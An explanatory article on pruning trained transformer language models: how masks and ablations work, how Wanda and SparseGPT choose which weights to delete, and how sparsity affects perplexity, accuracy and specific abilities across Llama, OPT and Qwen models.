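# Pruning and sparse subnetworks: how many of a trained transformer's weights carry its function

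## What it means to prune a transformer and what the result can show

Pruning removes weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from a trained neural network. A large language model has billions of weights. Nearly all such models are transformers, networks that predict the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Pruning is older than the transformer. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Optimal Brain Damage, a method that Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1989. Engineers prune because a smaller model costs less to store and run. Researchers who study how models work prune because deleting part of a network and watching what fails is a direct way to find out where its abilities are located.

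Whether a transformer's learned function appears concentrated in a few weights or spread over many depends heavily on what the experimenter removes and how they measure the damage. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) deleted half the weights of models with about 175 billion parameters, without retraining and with little loss in performance. Yet some models stop producing sensible text when an experimenter sets one particular weight to zero.

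### Where the weights sit

Inside a transformer every token has a running vector, the residual stream. In Llama-7B, the smallest of the models that Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, released at Meta, this vector holds 4,096 numbers. It begins as a row of an embedding table and then passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it:

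new stream = old stream + block(normalised old stream)

The residual stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus the sum of all block outputs so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this fact. Deleting a block removes its term from the sum. The terms from earlier blocks don't change, but every later block receives an altered input.

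Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer of Llama-7B has 32 parallel attention heads. A head uses query and key matrices to compute how strongly the current token should draw on each earlier one, a value matrix to extract the information to carry over, and an output matrix to add the result to the residual stream. Combined across all the heads in a layer, each of these four matrices is 4,096 by 4,096.

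The feed-forward block processes each token separately, using 11,008 neurons and three matrices. The gate and up matrices each compute one number per neuron from the stream. Each neuron applies a smooth function to its gate number and multiplies the result by its up number. The third matrix, the down projection, turns the 11,008 products back into 4,096 numbers for the stream.

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) gives the number of weights in a Llama model as layers × (4d² + 3 × d × f), where d is the width of the stream and f is the number of neurons in a feed-forward block. Hugging Face's *Llama-3.2-3B / configuration_llama.py*, a settings file from a widely used model library, lists a default vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which fixes the size of the embedding table.

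| Part of Llama-7B | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 4 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 67.1 million |
| Feed-forward, one layer | 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 | 135.3 million |
| One whole layer | sum of the two | 202.4 million |
| All layers | 32 × 202.4 million | 6.48 billion |
| Embedding table and output matrix | 2 × 32,000 × 4,096 | 0.26 billion |

The total of 6.74 billion agrees with the 6.7 billion that Touvron and colleagues report. Pruning studies commonly leave the embedding table and the output matrix alone and delete only from the 6.5 billion weights in the layers. Two thirds of those weights are feed-forward. In newer designs, where several heads share keys and values, the feed-forward share of a layer exceeds 80%, according to the counts in *LILA* (2026), a paper on removing neurons.

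### Masks, ablations and perplexity

Pruning multiplies each weight of the original trained network, called the dense model, by either 0 or 1. The list of these zeros and ones is the mask. A weight matrix W becomes M ⊙ W, where M is its mask and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The weights multiplied by 1 form a subnetwork. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero, so 70% sparsity leaves 30% of the weights.

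Unstructured pruning can zero any individual weight in a matrix. Structured pruning removes whole units such as neurons, heads or layers, so one mask entry controls many weights. The mask in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) has one entry per feed-forward neuron. Each such neuron in a Llama model has weights in three matrices, and *Multi-Objective Structured Pruning of LLMs for Latency and Model Size Optimization* (2026) treats them as a group that must be removed together. In Llama-7B, this group has 12,288 weights, a head has 2.1 million and a layer has 202 million. Structured pruning yields smaller matrices that run faster on ordinary hardware, but it cannot keep a few important weights in a unit that is otherwise dispensable.

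Sparsity percentages for the two kinds of pruning cannot be compared directly either. For a structured method, 25% sparsity may mean that it removes 25% of the feed-forward neurons. *LILA* calculates that this is 16% of all weights in Llama-2-7B, a model of the same dimensions.

Instead of deleting weights, interpretability researchers more often switch off a component's output, which is called ablation. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, which for an attention head has exactly the same effect as pruning the head's part of the output matrix. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a sample of text. Researchers prefer an average because later layers were trained with the component's usual output in their input. A zero may be unlike anything they ever received, and some of the damage then comes from the unfamiliar input. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous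 Effects*, notes that researchers generally regard zero ablation as unprincipled unless zero is the component's normal resting value. He also shows that an average can be a state that never occurs, using the example of two neurons whose joint activity always lies on a circle but whose mean is at the centre.

The choice between zero and mean ablation can change whether a component appears important. If a component's output is large but almost constant, zero ablation may severely damage the model while mean ablation has little effect, because the mean is close to the output it replaces. However, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, repeated their experiments on five models with mean instead of zero ablation and reached the same conclusions.

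Most pruning papers measure the damage with perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Dense Llama-7B has an average loss of 1.737 nats per token on the WikiText test, so its perplexity is e^1.737 = 5.68. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 5.68 tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and an even guess over the whole vocabulary would score 32,000.

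### Four questions

Authors call weights "important" in at least four senses, and an experiment that settles one of them can leave the others open.

To find out whether a model can do without certain weights, an experimenter deletes them, leaves the rest unchanged and runs a broad test. One-shot pruning deletes a large share of the network's weights in a single round, with no retraining afterwards. If the pruned model still does well, the dense model didn't need those weights for that test.

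For a given mask and test, if the remaining weights are left unchanged, pruning succeeds exactly when those weights are sufficient. In practice, though, researchers ask about sufficiency for much smaller subnetworks and usually for a single task. They look for a circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out the task, and ablate everything else. A circuit can pass that test even if the rest of the model contains a second one just as good. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a search for the circuit that handles the concept of living things, therefore also tested the effect of removing the circuit. The researchers ablated its connections from the full model and compared the damage with that from ablating random groups of connections of the same size. They also deleted the circuit, repeated the search on what was left, and found no strong backup.

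Some pruning experiments test whether the remaining weights can learn the task, either by training them further or by resetting them to early values and training again. Sun and colleagues pruned Llama-7B to 50% sparsity, which raised its perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26. They then held the mask fixed and trained the remaining weights for up to three days on four graphics processors, and perplexity fell to 5.98. This shows what a network with half its weights removed can learn, but it is weak evidence about which weights carried the dense model's function, because training changed the remaining weights.

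Does removing these few weights break the model? Any removal costs something, so the damage needs a baseline. Li and Subramani use a random set with the same number of components and the same mix of types, drawn from outside the circuit, and define

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

A high value shows that the model relies on these components more than on others like them, but not that the function is stored only there. For example, super weights are single weights whose removal destroys a model's ability to produce text, yet none of them could produce text without the rest of the model.

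### Two weights that do the same job

Suppose a neuron should switch on when a certain input is present. Two weights each deliver a signal of 1 to it whenever that input appears, and the neuron outputs 1 if it receives at least 1 in total. Either weight can be removed without changing the output, but removing both drops it to 0. A weight can therefore be removable on its own even though it carries a signal every time the input appears.

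*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate and distinguishes it from an AND gate, where the neuron needs both signals, and an ADDER gate, where the neuron's output is proportional to the signals' sum. If the intact output is 1 in each case, the losses are as follows.

| Arrangement | Loss from deleting one weight | Sum of the two single losses | Loss from deleting both |
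|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The effects of removing each weight alone add up to the effect of removing both only in the ADDER gate. In the OR gate they add up to zero, and in the AND gate they add up to twice the joint effect. The OR gate is therefore a problem for a pruning rule that scores each weight by the damage its own removal does. The rule gives both weights a score of zero, and deleting every weight that scores zero removes the function.

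A search for the smallest circuit has a different flaw, because it leaves out connections that take part in the task. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest set of connections that reproduces the model's output keeps every connection of the AND and ADDER gates but only one from each OR gate. Since the choice within an OR gate is arbitrary, two runs of the search can return different circuits.

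It is less clear how often real models contain such duplicates. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated strict simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that the effects of several components on one outcome are usually additive, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. He also pointed to documented cases of backup, where one component takes over only after another fails. Chen and colleagues have since reported OR gates in language models, typically joining backup paths for the same function. Their method infers the type of gate by comparing two kinds of intervention, and they say it can mistake an ADDER for an OR when the two interventions are not on the same scale. Even if strict duplicates are rare, checking for them is still difficult in practice. Testing every pair of weights in the layers of Llama-7B would take about 2 × 10^19 experiments, and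 would still miss duplicates that come in threes.

### Why no single count exists

How many of Llama-7B's 6.5 billion weights are necessary depends on choices the experimenter makes.

The result depends on the rule for picking which weights to delete. At 50% sparsity, Sun and colleagues got a perplexity of 17.29 on Llama-7B by deleting the smallest weights, and 7.26 with a rule that also takes into account the size of the signal each weight receives. A mask that works proves that its number of weights is enough, but a failed mask doesn't prove that the number is too small, because nobody can try every other mask of the same size. Circuit searches also depend on the selection method. Li and Subramani ran two standard scoring methods on the same tasks, and on average only 23% of the components that appeared in either method's circuit appeared in both.

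The effect of pruning also depends on whether the remaining weights may change. In the ADDER gate above, deleting one weight halves the output, but doubling the other restores it, so the deleted weight was needed only while the other was frozen. Adjustment also helps at full scale. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Llama-7B with 70% of its weights removed had a perplexity of 84.50, and adjusting the remaining weights lowered it to 29.65, which is still far worse than the dense model. They conclude that a subnetwork exists exactly inside the dense model if it works with its weights untouched, but only in the model's neighbourhood if its weights need adjustment.

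The number of weights that count as dispensable also depends on how much loss is tolerated. The better of the two 50% masks raises Llama-7B's perplexity by 28%, and further training of the remaining weights reduces that increase to 5%. Someone who accepts a 10% increase would conclude that half the weights are dispensable only if the rest are retrained.

The choice of test can matter as much as any of these. When the same rule pruned half the weights of Llama-7B and Llama-65B, loss on WikiText rose by 0.25 nats per token for both models. For Llama-65B, that meant a rise in perplexity from 3.56 to 4.57. But average accuracy on seven multiple-choice and reasoning tasks fell by 5.8 points for Llama-7B and only 0.3 for Llama-65B, which alone would suggest that pruning barely affected the larger model. Perplexity reflects every shift in the probability of the right token, while multiple-choice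 accuracy changes only when the model's top-rated answer changes.

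## Deleting single weights without retraining

One-shot pruning must rank billions of weights without testing each one. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. Sun and colleagues' rule, Wanda, also considers the input each weight receives. SparseGPT uses those inputs too, and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion.

Wanda and SparseGPT work on one weight matrix at a time. Call the matrix W, with one row per output and one column per input. Let X hold the inputs that reach W while the model reads the calibration data, a small sample of text. Both groups used the same kind of sample, 128 passages from a collection of web pages named C4. The goal is to keep the matrix's output on this sample as close as possible to the original, which means minimising

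‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

where M is the mask and Ŵ holds the weights after any adjustment. Finding the best mask and the best weights together is NP-hard, so every practical method approximates. The model's loss on the next token plays no part in either rule. The experimenter puts the pruned matrices back into the model and only then learns what happened to perplexity.

### Magnitude and Wanda

Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute value, |W_ij|, and sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. On small image networks this often removes half the weights with very little loss, but language models can fail after losing far fewer. When Sun and colleagues deleted the smallest 10% of Pythia-12B's weights, perplexity rose from 8.59 to 128. Deleting 20% of OPT-13B's weights raised its perplexity from 10.13 to about 9,000.

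Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, but a weight's contribution to the output also depends on the size of its input. A weight of 0.1 with a typical input of 50 contributes about 5, while a weight of 1 with a typical input of 1 contributes about 1, yet magnitude pruning deletes the 0.1 weight first. Large language models have a few inputs roughly 100 times larger than the rest, so such mistakes can do serious damage to the model.

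Wanda corrects for this by multiplying the two quantities:

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

Here ‖X_j‖₂ is the norm of input j, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens in the calibration data. Wanda compares scores only within a row, so at 50% sparsity every output loses exactly half of its incoming weights. It prunes the layers in order and measures each layer's inputs after pruning the layers before it.

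Sun and colleagues also varied which weights were ranked against each other. At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning gave Llama-7B a perplexity of 17.29 when it ranked all the weights of a matrix together, and 8.86 when it ranked weights only against others that share their input. Wanda produces the same mask in the second case, because weights that share an input have the same input norm. Most of the damage from magnitude pruning therefore came from comparing weights whose inputs have different scales. Wanda reached 7.95 when it ranked the whole matrix together and 7.26 when it ranked each row separately. Ranking by row brought no such benefit in image classifiers, and it isn't clear why language models differ.

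### From Optimal Brain Damage to SparseGPT

Both newer rules build on work from around 1990. In Optimal Brain Damage, LeCun and colleagues estimated how much deleting a weight would raise a network's training loss. At the end of training, small changes to the weights have almost no first-order effect on the loss, so they approximated the rise with the second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ. Here δ lists the changes to the weights, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. To simplify the calculation, they kept only the diagonal of H, which ignores interactions between weights.

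In 1993 Babak Hassibi and colleagues published Optimal Brain Surgeon, which also keeps the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. These entries measure how weights interact, so the method can calculate how to adjust the remaining weights to compensate for a deletion.

SparseGPT applies the surgeon's formulas to the output of a single matrix instead of the loss of the whole network. The error is then exactly quadratic, with H = XXᵀ, so the formulas hold exactly for one deletion. Deleting weight w_m and adjusting the others in its row optimally gives

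error = w_m² ÷ [H⁻¹]_mm

change to the row = −(w_m ÷ [H⁻¹]_mm) × column m of H⁻¹

If the other weights in the row stay fixed, deleting weight w_m causes an error of w_m² × H_mm. H_mm is the squared norm of input m, so this error is the square of Wanda's score. Sun and colleagues therefore describe Wanda as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage, applied to one output at a time.

A row with two weights shows how much adjustment can achieve. Let both weights equal 1, so that the output is x₁ + x₂. Let each input have a mean square of 1 and let their correlation be 0.9. Then

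H = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1] and H⁻¹ = (1 ÷ 0.19) × [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1]

Deleting the first weight and leaving the second alone gives an error of 1. The formula instead raises the second weight by 0.9, to 1.9, so that it supplies most of the signal the first used to carry, and the error falls to 0.19. The new output, 1.9x₂, differs from the old one by x₁ − 0.9x₂, and the mean square of that difference is 1 − 1.62 + 0.81 = 0.19. The intact output has a mean square of 3.8, so the error is 26% of that without the adjustment and 5% with it.

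If the inputs have correlation r, the error after adjustment is 1 − r², so adjustment doesn't help when they are uncorrelated. Adjustment also increases the error from the next deletion. Deleting the second weight at the start would have caused an error of 1 (0.19 with adjustment), but the weight is now 1.9, so deleting it adds 1.9² = 3.61. The two deletions together produce an error of 3.8, which is the whole output. As with the OR gate, low scores for the weights separately don't guarantee that both can be deleted.

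A row of a real weight matrix has thousands of weights, and each row needs its own mask. Solving every row exactly would take time proportional to the fourth power of the model's width. Frantar and Alistarh reduce this to the third power by letting each deletion change only the weights to its right, so that all rows can share the same sequence of inverse matrices.

1. Compute H from the calibration data, add a small constant to its diagonal and invert it.
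2. Take the next 128 columns, score every weight in them by the surgeon's error, and mark the lowest-scoring share for deletion.
3. Go through those columns from left to right. Zero each marked weight and spread the compensating change over the weights to its right in the same row.
4. Move to the next 128 columns and score the weights there at their new values.

For a model with 175 billion weights this takes about four hours on a single graphics processor.

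The restriction leaves weights near the right-hand edge with few neighbours to compensate for their removal. In *ROSE*, Su and Wang (2026) tracked the error as SparseGPT pruned an attention output matrix in the first layer of Llama-2-7B. The error rose most sharply late in pruning, at a block of columns with many large weights. The earlier they moved that block in the pruning order, the smaller the final error became. Their method uses Wanda's score to estimate the loss from pruning each block, then prunes the blocks with the largest estimated loss first.

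Reordering helps whole models only modestly. At 70% sparsity, it lowered the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 27.68 to 26.38 and that of Llama-2-70B from 9.34 to 9.29. On Llama-3-8B, it raised perplexity slightly at 60% sparsity, from 15.23 to 15.50, and lowered it from 203 to 172 at 80%, where the model is useless either way. SparseGPT usually adjusts the remaining weights only slightly. Su and Wang also report that it changes more than 80% of weights by less than 30% of their original value.

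### The results of 2023

OPT-175B, which Meta released in 2022, was the first model of its size used to compare these methods. Magnitude pruning could remove about 10% of its weights before perplexity rose noticeably, and the model collapsed beyond 30%. SparseGPT could remove 50 to 60%. With half the weights removed, the model's perplexity was 8.21 using SparseGPT and about 43,000 using magnitude pruning, compared with 8.35 for the dense model. Frantar and Alistarh attribute SparseGPT's slight improvement over the dense model to the particular test text. Average accuracy on five tasks also hardly changed, from 70.29% before SparseGPT to 70.52% after.

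At 50% sparsity, SparseGPT raised the perplexity of Llama-7B from 5.68 to 7.22. Wanda raised it to 7.26, almost the same, without adjusting the remaining weights. Sun and colleagues also measured zero-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly with no worked examples in the prompt. Wanda lowered it from 59.99% to 54.21% on Llama-7B, but only from 67.08% to 67.03% on Llama-2-70B. The perplexity of Llama-2-70B still rose clearly, from 3.12 to 3.98, as it did for Llama-65B.

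### Why it matters that Wanda changes nothing else

When SparseGPT succeeds, the deleted weights may have contributed little, or the adjusted weights may now compensate for their loss, as in the example with two weights. Wanda doesn't adjust the remaining weights, so its success shows that the dense model already contained a subnetwork with half the weights and most of the ability.

The function that remains after Wanda prunes a model must come from the weights themselves, because Wanda takes very little information from the calibration text. Choosing a mask could otherwise be a kind of training, since billions of yes-or-no decisions can hold a great deal of information. For Llama-7B, Wanda makes 6.5 billion decisions using about 745,000 input norms from the calibration text, counting inputs shared by several matrices only once. It also works almost as well with one passage as with 128, whereas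 SparseGPT's perplexity on Llama-7B rises above 10 with one passage.

Sun and colleagues tried applying SparseGPT's update to the remaining weights after Wanda had chosen which ones to delete. At 50% sparsity the update gave no improvement, leaving perplexity at 7.26 or 7.32, depending on the variant. *Pruner-Zero* (2024) found a better mask through an automated search over scoring formulas. It reached a perplexity of 6.95 on Llama-7B, lower than SparseGPT's, also without changing the remaining weights.

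At higher sparsity, the choice of pruning rule and the adjustment of the remaining weights both matter far more. In *The Sparsity Whisperer*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) pruned 65% of Llama-2-7B, which had a perplexity of 5.12 in their test before pruning. Wanda raised this to 18.81. Their rule, Wisp+, replaces the input norm with a measure of how much an input varies between the pairs of tokens that a neuron separates most strongly. It reached 13.17 without changing any remaining weight. SparseGPT reached 10.64, and the best combination of their method with a stronger optimiser reached 7.94. From 70% sparsity upwards, one-shot methods break down on models of this size. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports a perplexity of 77 for Wanda on Llama-2-7B at 70% sparsity and over 2,000 at 80%.

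Deleting half the weights at random would test how much this success depends on choosing the right ones, but the main comparisons in the Wanda and SparseGPT papers do not include that control. The nearest substitute is a set of older scoring rules that Sun and colleagues took from work on BERT, a smaller language model. Four of them, all designed for pruning combined with training, gave Llama-7B perplexities between 89 and 349 at 50% sparsity. So whether Llama-7B can lose half its weights depends on which half is removed. Those four rules may do better or worse than chance, so their results don't show how much random deletion would raise perplexity.

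### Pruning one part at a time

Scores such as Wanda's assume that the damage from separate deletions adds up. An experiment by Kong and colleagues allows a rough test of this for whole groups of matrices. They pruned one kind of matrix throughout Llama-2-7B in the 2:4 pattern and left the others dense. This pattern zeroes two of every four neighbouring weights, an arrangement that graphics processors can exploit. The increases in loss below are calculated from their perplexities for Wanda.

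| Part pruned to 2:4 | Share of weights | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate matrices | 22.3% | 0.13 |
| Up matrices | 22.3% | 0.09 |
| Down projections | 22.3% | 0.09 |
| Attention matrices | 33.1% | 0.27 |
| Sum of the four rises | | 0.58 |
| All four parts pruned together | 100% | 0.72 |

Pruning everything at once does about a quarter more damage than the results from pruning each part separately would suggest. The figures are consistent with two explanations. The parts may partly substitute for one another, as the inputs to an OR gate can, or errors from one matrix may give later matrices inputs that they handle badly.

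Pruning attention does the most damage for its share of the weights, but SparseGPT's adjustment reduces that damage from 0.27 to 0.12 nats. When Frantar and Alistarh pruned only two thirds of the layers of their largest models to the 2:4 pattern, they got the best results by leaving the last third unpruned.

### Are larger models easier to prune?

Frantar and Alistarh wrote that larger models are more compressible, and results from the OPT family support this. Removing half the weights with SparseGPT raised the loss by 0.29 nats in the model with 125 million weights, 0.18 at 1.3 billion and 0.06 at 6.7 billion. At 66 billion and above, the loss did not rise. Frantar and Alistarh suspected that the largest models have more weights than they need.

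The results for Llama models are less clear-cut. The most useful comparison is by Kong and colleagues, who applied the same methods to two generations of Llama, at sizes from 7 to 405 billion parameters. The table shows their results for Wanda. Accuracy is the average over six tasks, which they did not run on the 405-billion-parameter model because of the cost.

| Model | Dense perplexity | Perplexity at 50% | Rise in loss at 50% (nats) | Rise in loss at 65% (nats) | Accuracy, dense → 50% |
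|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.12 | 6.31 | 0.21 | 1.30 | 53.2 → 47.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.57 | 5.47 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 57.0 → 52.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.12 | 3.91 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 65.2 → 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.84 | 8.76 | 0.41 | 1.83 | 61.5 → 50.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.64 | 5.29 | 0.70 | 1.31 | 70.6 → 65.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.34 | 2.75 | 0.72 | 1.44 | – |

The claim that larger models tolerate pruning better holds for accuracy in both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. It does not hold for loss at 50% sparsity, where size makes little difference in Llama 2 and loss rises more in the larger Llama 3.1 models. At 65% sparsity, loss rises less in the larger Llama 2 models, and less in the Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights than in the one with 8 billion.

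The calibration text may have distorted Kong and colleagues' perplexity results, because they took it from the training portion of WikiText and measured perplexity on the test portion. The effect seems small, since Sun and colleagues calibrated on web pages and got a perplexity of 6.42 for Llama-2-7B, compared with Kong and colleagues' 6.31. *OPTIMA* (2025) finds the same split between perplexity and accuracy in Llama-3.1-70B. Removing half the weights raised perplexity from 2.81 to 5.70 but lowered accuracy only from 70.35% to 67.04%. Recalculating the remaining weights with a more exact method barely helped, leaving perplexity at 5.68.

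A more serious problem is that Llama-3.1-405B has probably memorised much of the test text, WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity of 1.34 means that it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 75%, and no one can predict unfamiliar prose that well. Part of the rise in loss would then reflect damage to memorised passages, and this would affect the largest models most. The loss figures for Llama-3.1-70B and 405B may therefore be a poor guide to how well those models handle new text after pruning.

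In Alibaba's Qwen3 family (2025), the larger models lose less from pruning, as measured by both perplexity and accuracy. *S$^3$* (2026) applied SparseGPT with the 2:4 pattern to three small versions. Perplexity per word rose almost fivefold (from 26 to 126) at 0.6 billion weights, 2.7-fold at 1.7 billion and 1.8-fold at 4 billion. Kong and colleagues, using a different setup, found that SparseGPT lowered accuracy by 17 points in Qwen3-8B and 14 points in Qwen3-14B. The larger models also lose less from structured pruning. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), removing half of Qwen3-32B lowered accuracy from 72.12% to 66.48%, while removing half of Qwen3-4B lowered it from 65.38% to 47.63%.

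Larger models usually keep more of their accuracy after pruning, but this doesn't show that size itself creates spare weights. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023) studied networks that become sparse during training and have as much data as they can use. Sparsity shifted their curve of loss against model size by roughly the same factor at every size, so large models had no special tolerance for it. One explanation for the difference is that large finished models have often had little training for their size and don't yet use all their weights. If so, their tolerance for pruning would also depend on the amount of training text.

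### Are newer models harder to prune?

Within the Llama family, newer models lose more accuracy when pruned. At 50% sparsity, Llama-3.1-8B loses 10.7 points and Llama-2-7B loses 5.8. The 70-billion-weight versions lose 5.7 and 2.7 points, respectively. The newer models start with higher accuracy and so have more to lose, but this explains only part of the gap. Models ruined by pruning still score about 33% on these six tasks. Of their accuracy above that floor, Llama-3.1-8B loses 38% and Llama-2-7B loses 29%, while the 70-billion-weight versions lose 15% and 8%, respectively.

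*A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports a similar contrast in perplexity. Unstructured pruning with Wanda raised it from 4.57 to 5.54 in Llama-2-13B and from 5.83 to 8.96 in Llama-3-8B. Part of this difference may come from vocabulary size, which affects perplexity but not the accuracy figures. Llama 3 has 128,000 tokens and Llama 2 has 32,000, so each Llama 3 token covers more text on average, and the same amount of damage raises per-token perplexity more.

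The usual explanation for why Llama 3 is harder to prune than Llama 2 is that Meta trained it on about seven times as many tokens, 15 trillion in total. *GPTailor* (2025), which removes whole layers, also found Llama-3-8B less compressible than Llama-2-7B, and suggests that longer training spreads knowledge more densely and leaves fewer redundant layers. This is plausible, but the models also differ in vocabulary, context length and details of attention, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of training.

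*Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty, 2025) reports the same tendency across ten models. Llama-13B and OPT-30B stayed competitive up to 30 or 40% pruning, while Llama-3.2-3B's performance dropped sharply before 20%. However, the newer models are also the smaller ones, and the averages combine results from deleting single weights with results from removing layers and dimensions.

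Qwen3 is the best reason to doubt that newer models are always more fragile when pruned. Kong and colleagues pruned four models of similar size to the 2:4 pattern. The results for Wanda are listed below in order of model release.

| Model | Rise in loss (nats) | Accuracy, dense → pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.72 | 53.2 → 39.4 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.67 | 60.6 → 41.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.17 | 61.5 → 36.8 |
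| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 68.3 → 50.3 |

Qwen3-8B is the newest model, has the smallest rise in loss and keeps the highest accuracy. It loses more points than Llama-2-7B (18 against 14), but a smaller share of its ability above the floor (about half against two thirds). Llama-3.1-8B is the outlier. Qwen3-8B is still not easy to prune. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) let another language model decide how much to prune from each layer, and at 43% sparsity Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 77.38% to 56.67%.

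A proper test of whether more training text makes a model harder to prune would require training the same architecture on different amounts of text and then pruning each version. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) did this for quantization, which stores every weight with fewer digits. Quantizing after training did more damage to models trained on more text, at every model size. For a fixed amount of text, it did less damage to larger models. With enough training data, further training made the quantized model worse. The proposed reason is that longer training packs more information into the weights, so disturbing them destroys more. If pruning behaves the same way, this would explain why Llama 3 is more fragile and why larger models within a family tolerate pruning better. But quantization changes all weights slightly while pruning removes some entirely, so the result may not fully apply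 to pruning.

Evidence from pruning itself is thinner and mixed. *CAST* (2025) found that the amount of retraining models need to recover from 2:4-style sparsity grew roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens per weight in the original model, although this estimate rests on only a few models. *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models* (2023) found the opposite in BERT, where versions trained on more data tended to be sparser. BERT is far smaller than the Llama models and learns by filling in missing words, so it may be a poor guide to how they behave. Heavier training remains the most likely reason that Llama's share of dispensable weights has shrunk, but Qwen3 shows that the trend is not universal.

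## What models pruned without retraining can no longer do

Perplexity and average accuracy each combine many abilities in one number, so a pruned model can lose an ability while the number barely changes. For example, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads from models such as GPT-2-XL without making them worse at predicting WikiText, but the pruned models reproduced far fewer passages of their training text word for word.

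### Recalling facts and reading the prompt

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested separately two abilities that most benchmarks mix: recalling facts from training and using information in the prompt. They pruned OPT and Llama models of 13 to 33 billion weights with SparseGPT and found, for each task, the highest sparsity that kept average accuracy within 5% of its original value.

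| Task | What the prompt provides | Highest sparsity within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Question only | 30% |
| WebQuestions | Question only | 40% |
| TriviaQA with evidence | Question and supporting text | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions | Question and supporting text | 60% |
| DisentQA | Question and a text with a made-up answer | 70% |
| Linear classification | Labelled numerical examples | 60% |

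Of these tasks, DisentQA best shows whether a model is using the prompt, because the model can find a made-up answer only there. With an ordinary passage, a model that answers correctly may be remembering the fact. Linear classification requires more than copying, because the model has to work out a rule from the examples.

Jin and colleagues found the same contrast between dense models of different sizes, each trained separately, so the early loss of facts is not just a side effect of deleting weights. A network seems to need more weights to store facts than to use information in its prompt. Jin and colleagues also describe the weights responsible for learning from the prompt as a "remarkably small set". This is harder to accept, because a model of 13 billion weights still has about 5 billion at 60% sparsity, and SparseGPT has adjusted them.

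Later results show that other abilities can fail before fact recall. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama-3.1-8B to 60% sparsity with SparseGPT, using the usual C4 web pages as calibration data. The pruned model kept 84% of the dense model's score on commonsense tasks and 61% on a "general" group that includes TriviaQA, but only 14% in mathematics and 0.4% in programming. Part of the difference may arise because a program or a calculation needs many correct tokens in a row, while a trivia answer needs only a few.

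### How far the calibration text decides

The order in which abilities fail also depends on the calibration text. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other samples of the same size, 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each. All figures are percentage retention, averaged over eight random seeds.

| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 web pages | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
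| Mathematics problems (MetaMath) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Mixture weighted towards code | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 |
| Equal mixture of four kinds | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

The choice of calibration text hardly affects commonsense scores, but replacing C4 with the equal mixture restores half of the model's programming ability. The mixture also outperforms C4 on benchmarks that weren't used to build it.

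SparseGPT uses the calibration text both to choose which weights to delete and to adjust the rest, so these figures don't show which step is responsible. Wanda uses the text only to choose which weights to delete. On Llama-3.1-8B, moving from C4 to the equal mixture raised average retention by 18.8 points under SparseGPT but only 3.8 under Wanda, so most of SparseGPT's gain on that model probably came from adjusting the remaining weights. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same change raised average retention under Wanda by 13.9 points and retention in programming from 9% to 46%, so even the little information Wanda takes from the text had a large effect on how much of that model's programming ability survived.

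The choice of calibration data matters more at higher sparsity. At 30% sparsity, SparseGPT retained 93% of Llama-3.1-8B's average score when calibrated on C4 and 98% when calibrated on the equal mixture. At 60%, it retained 40% and 59%, respectively. The weights that look least useful on web pages are therefore mostly dispensable for programming and mathematics too, but this overlap shrinks as more weights are pruned.

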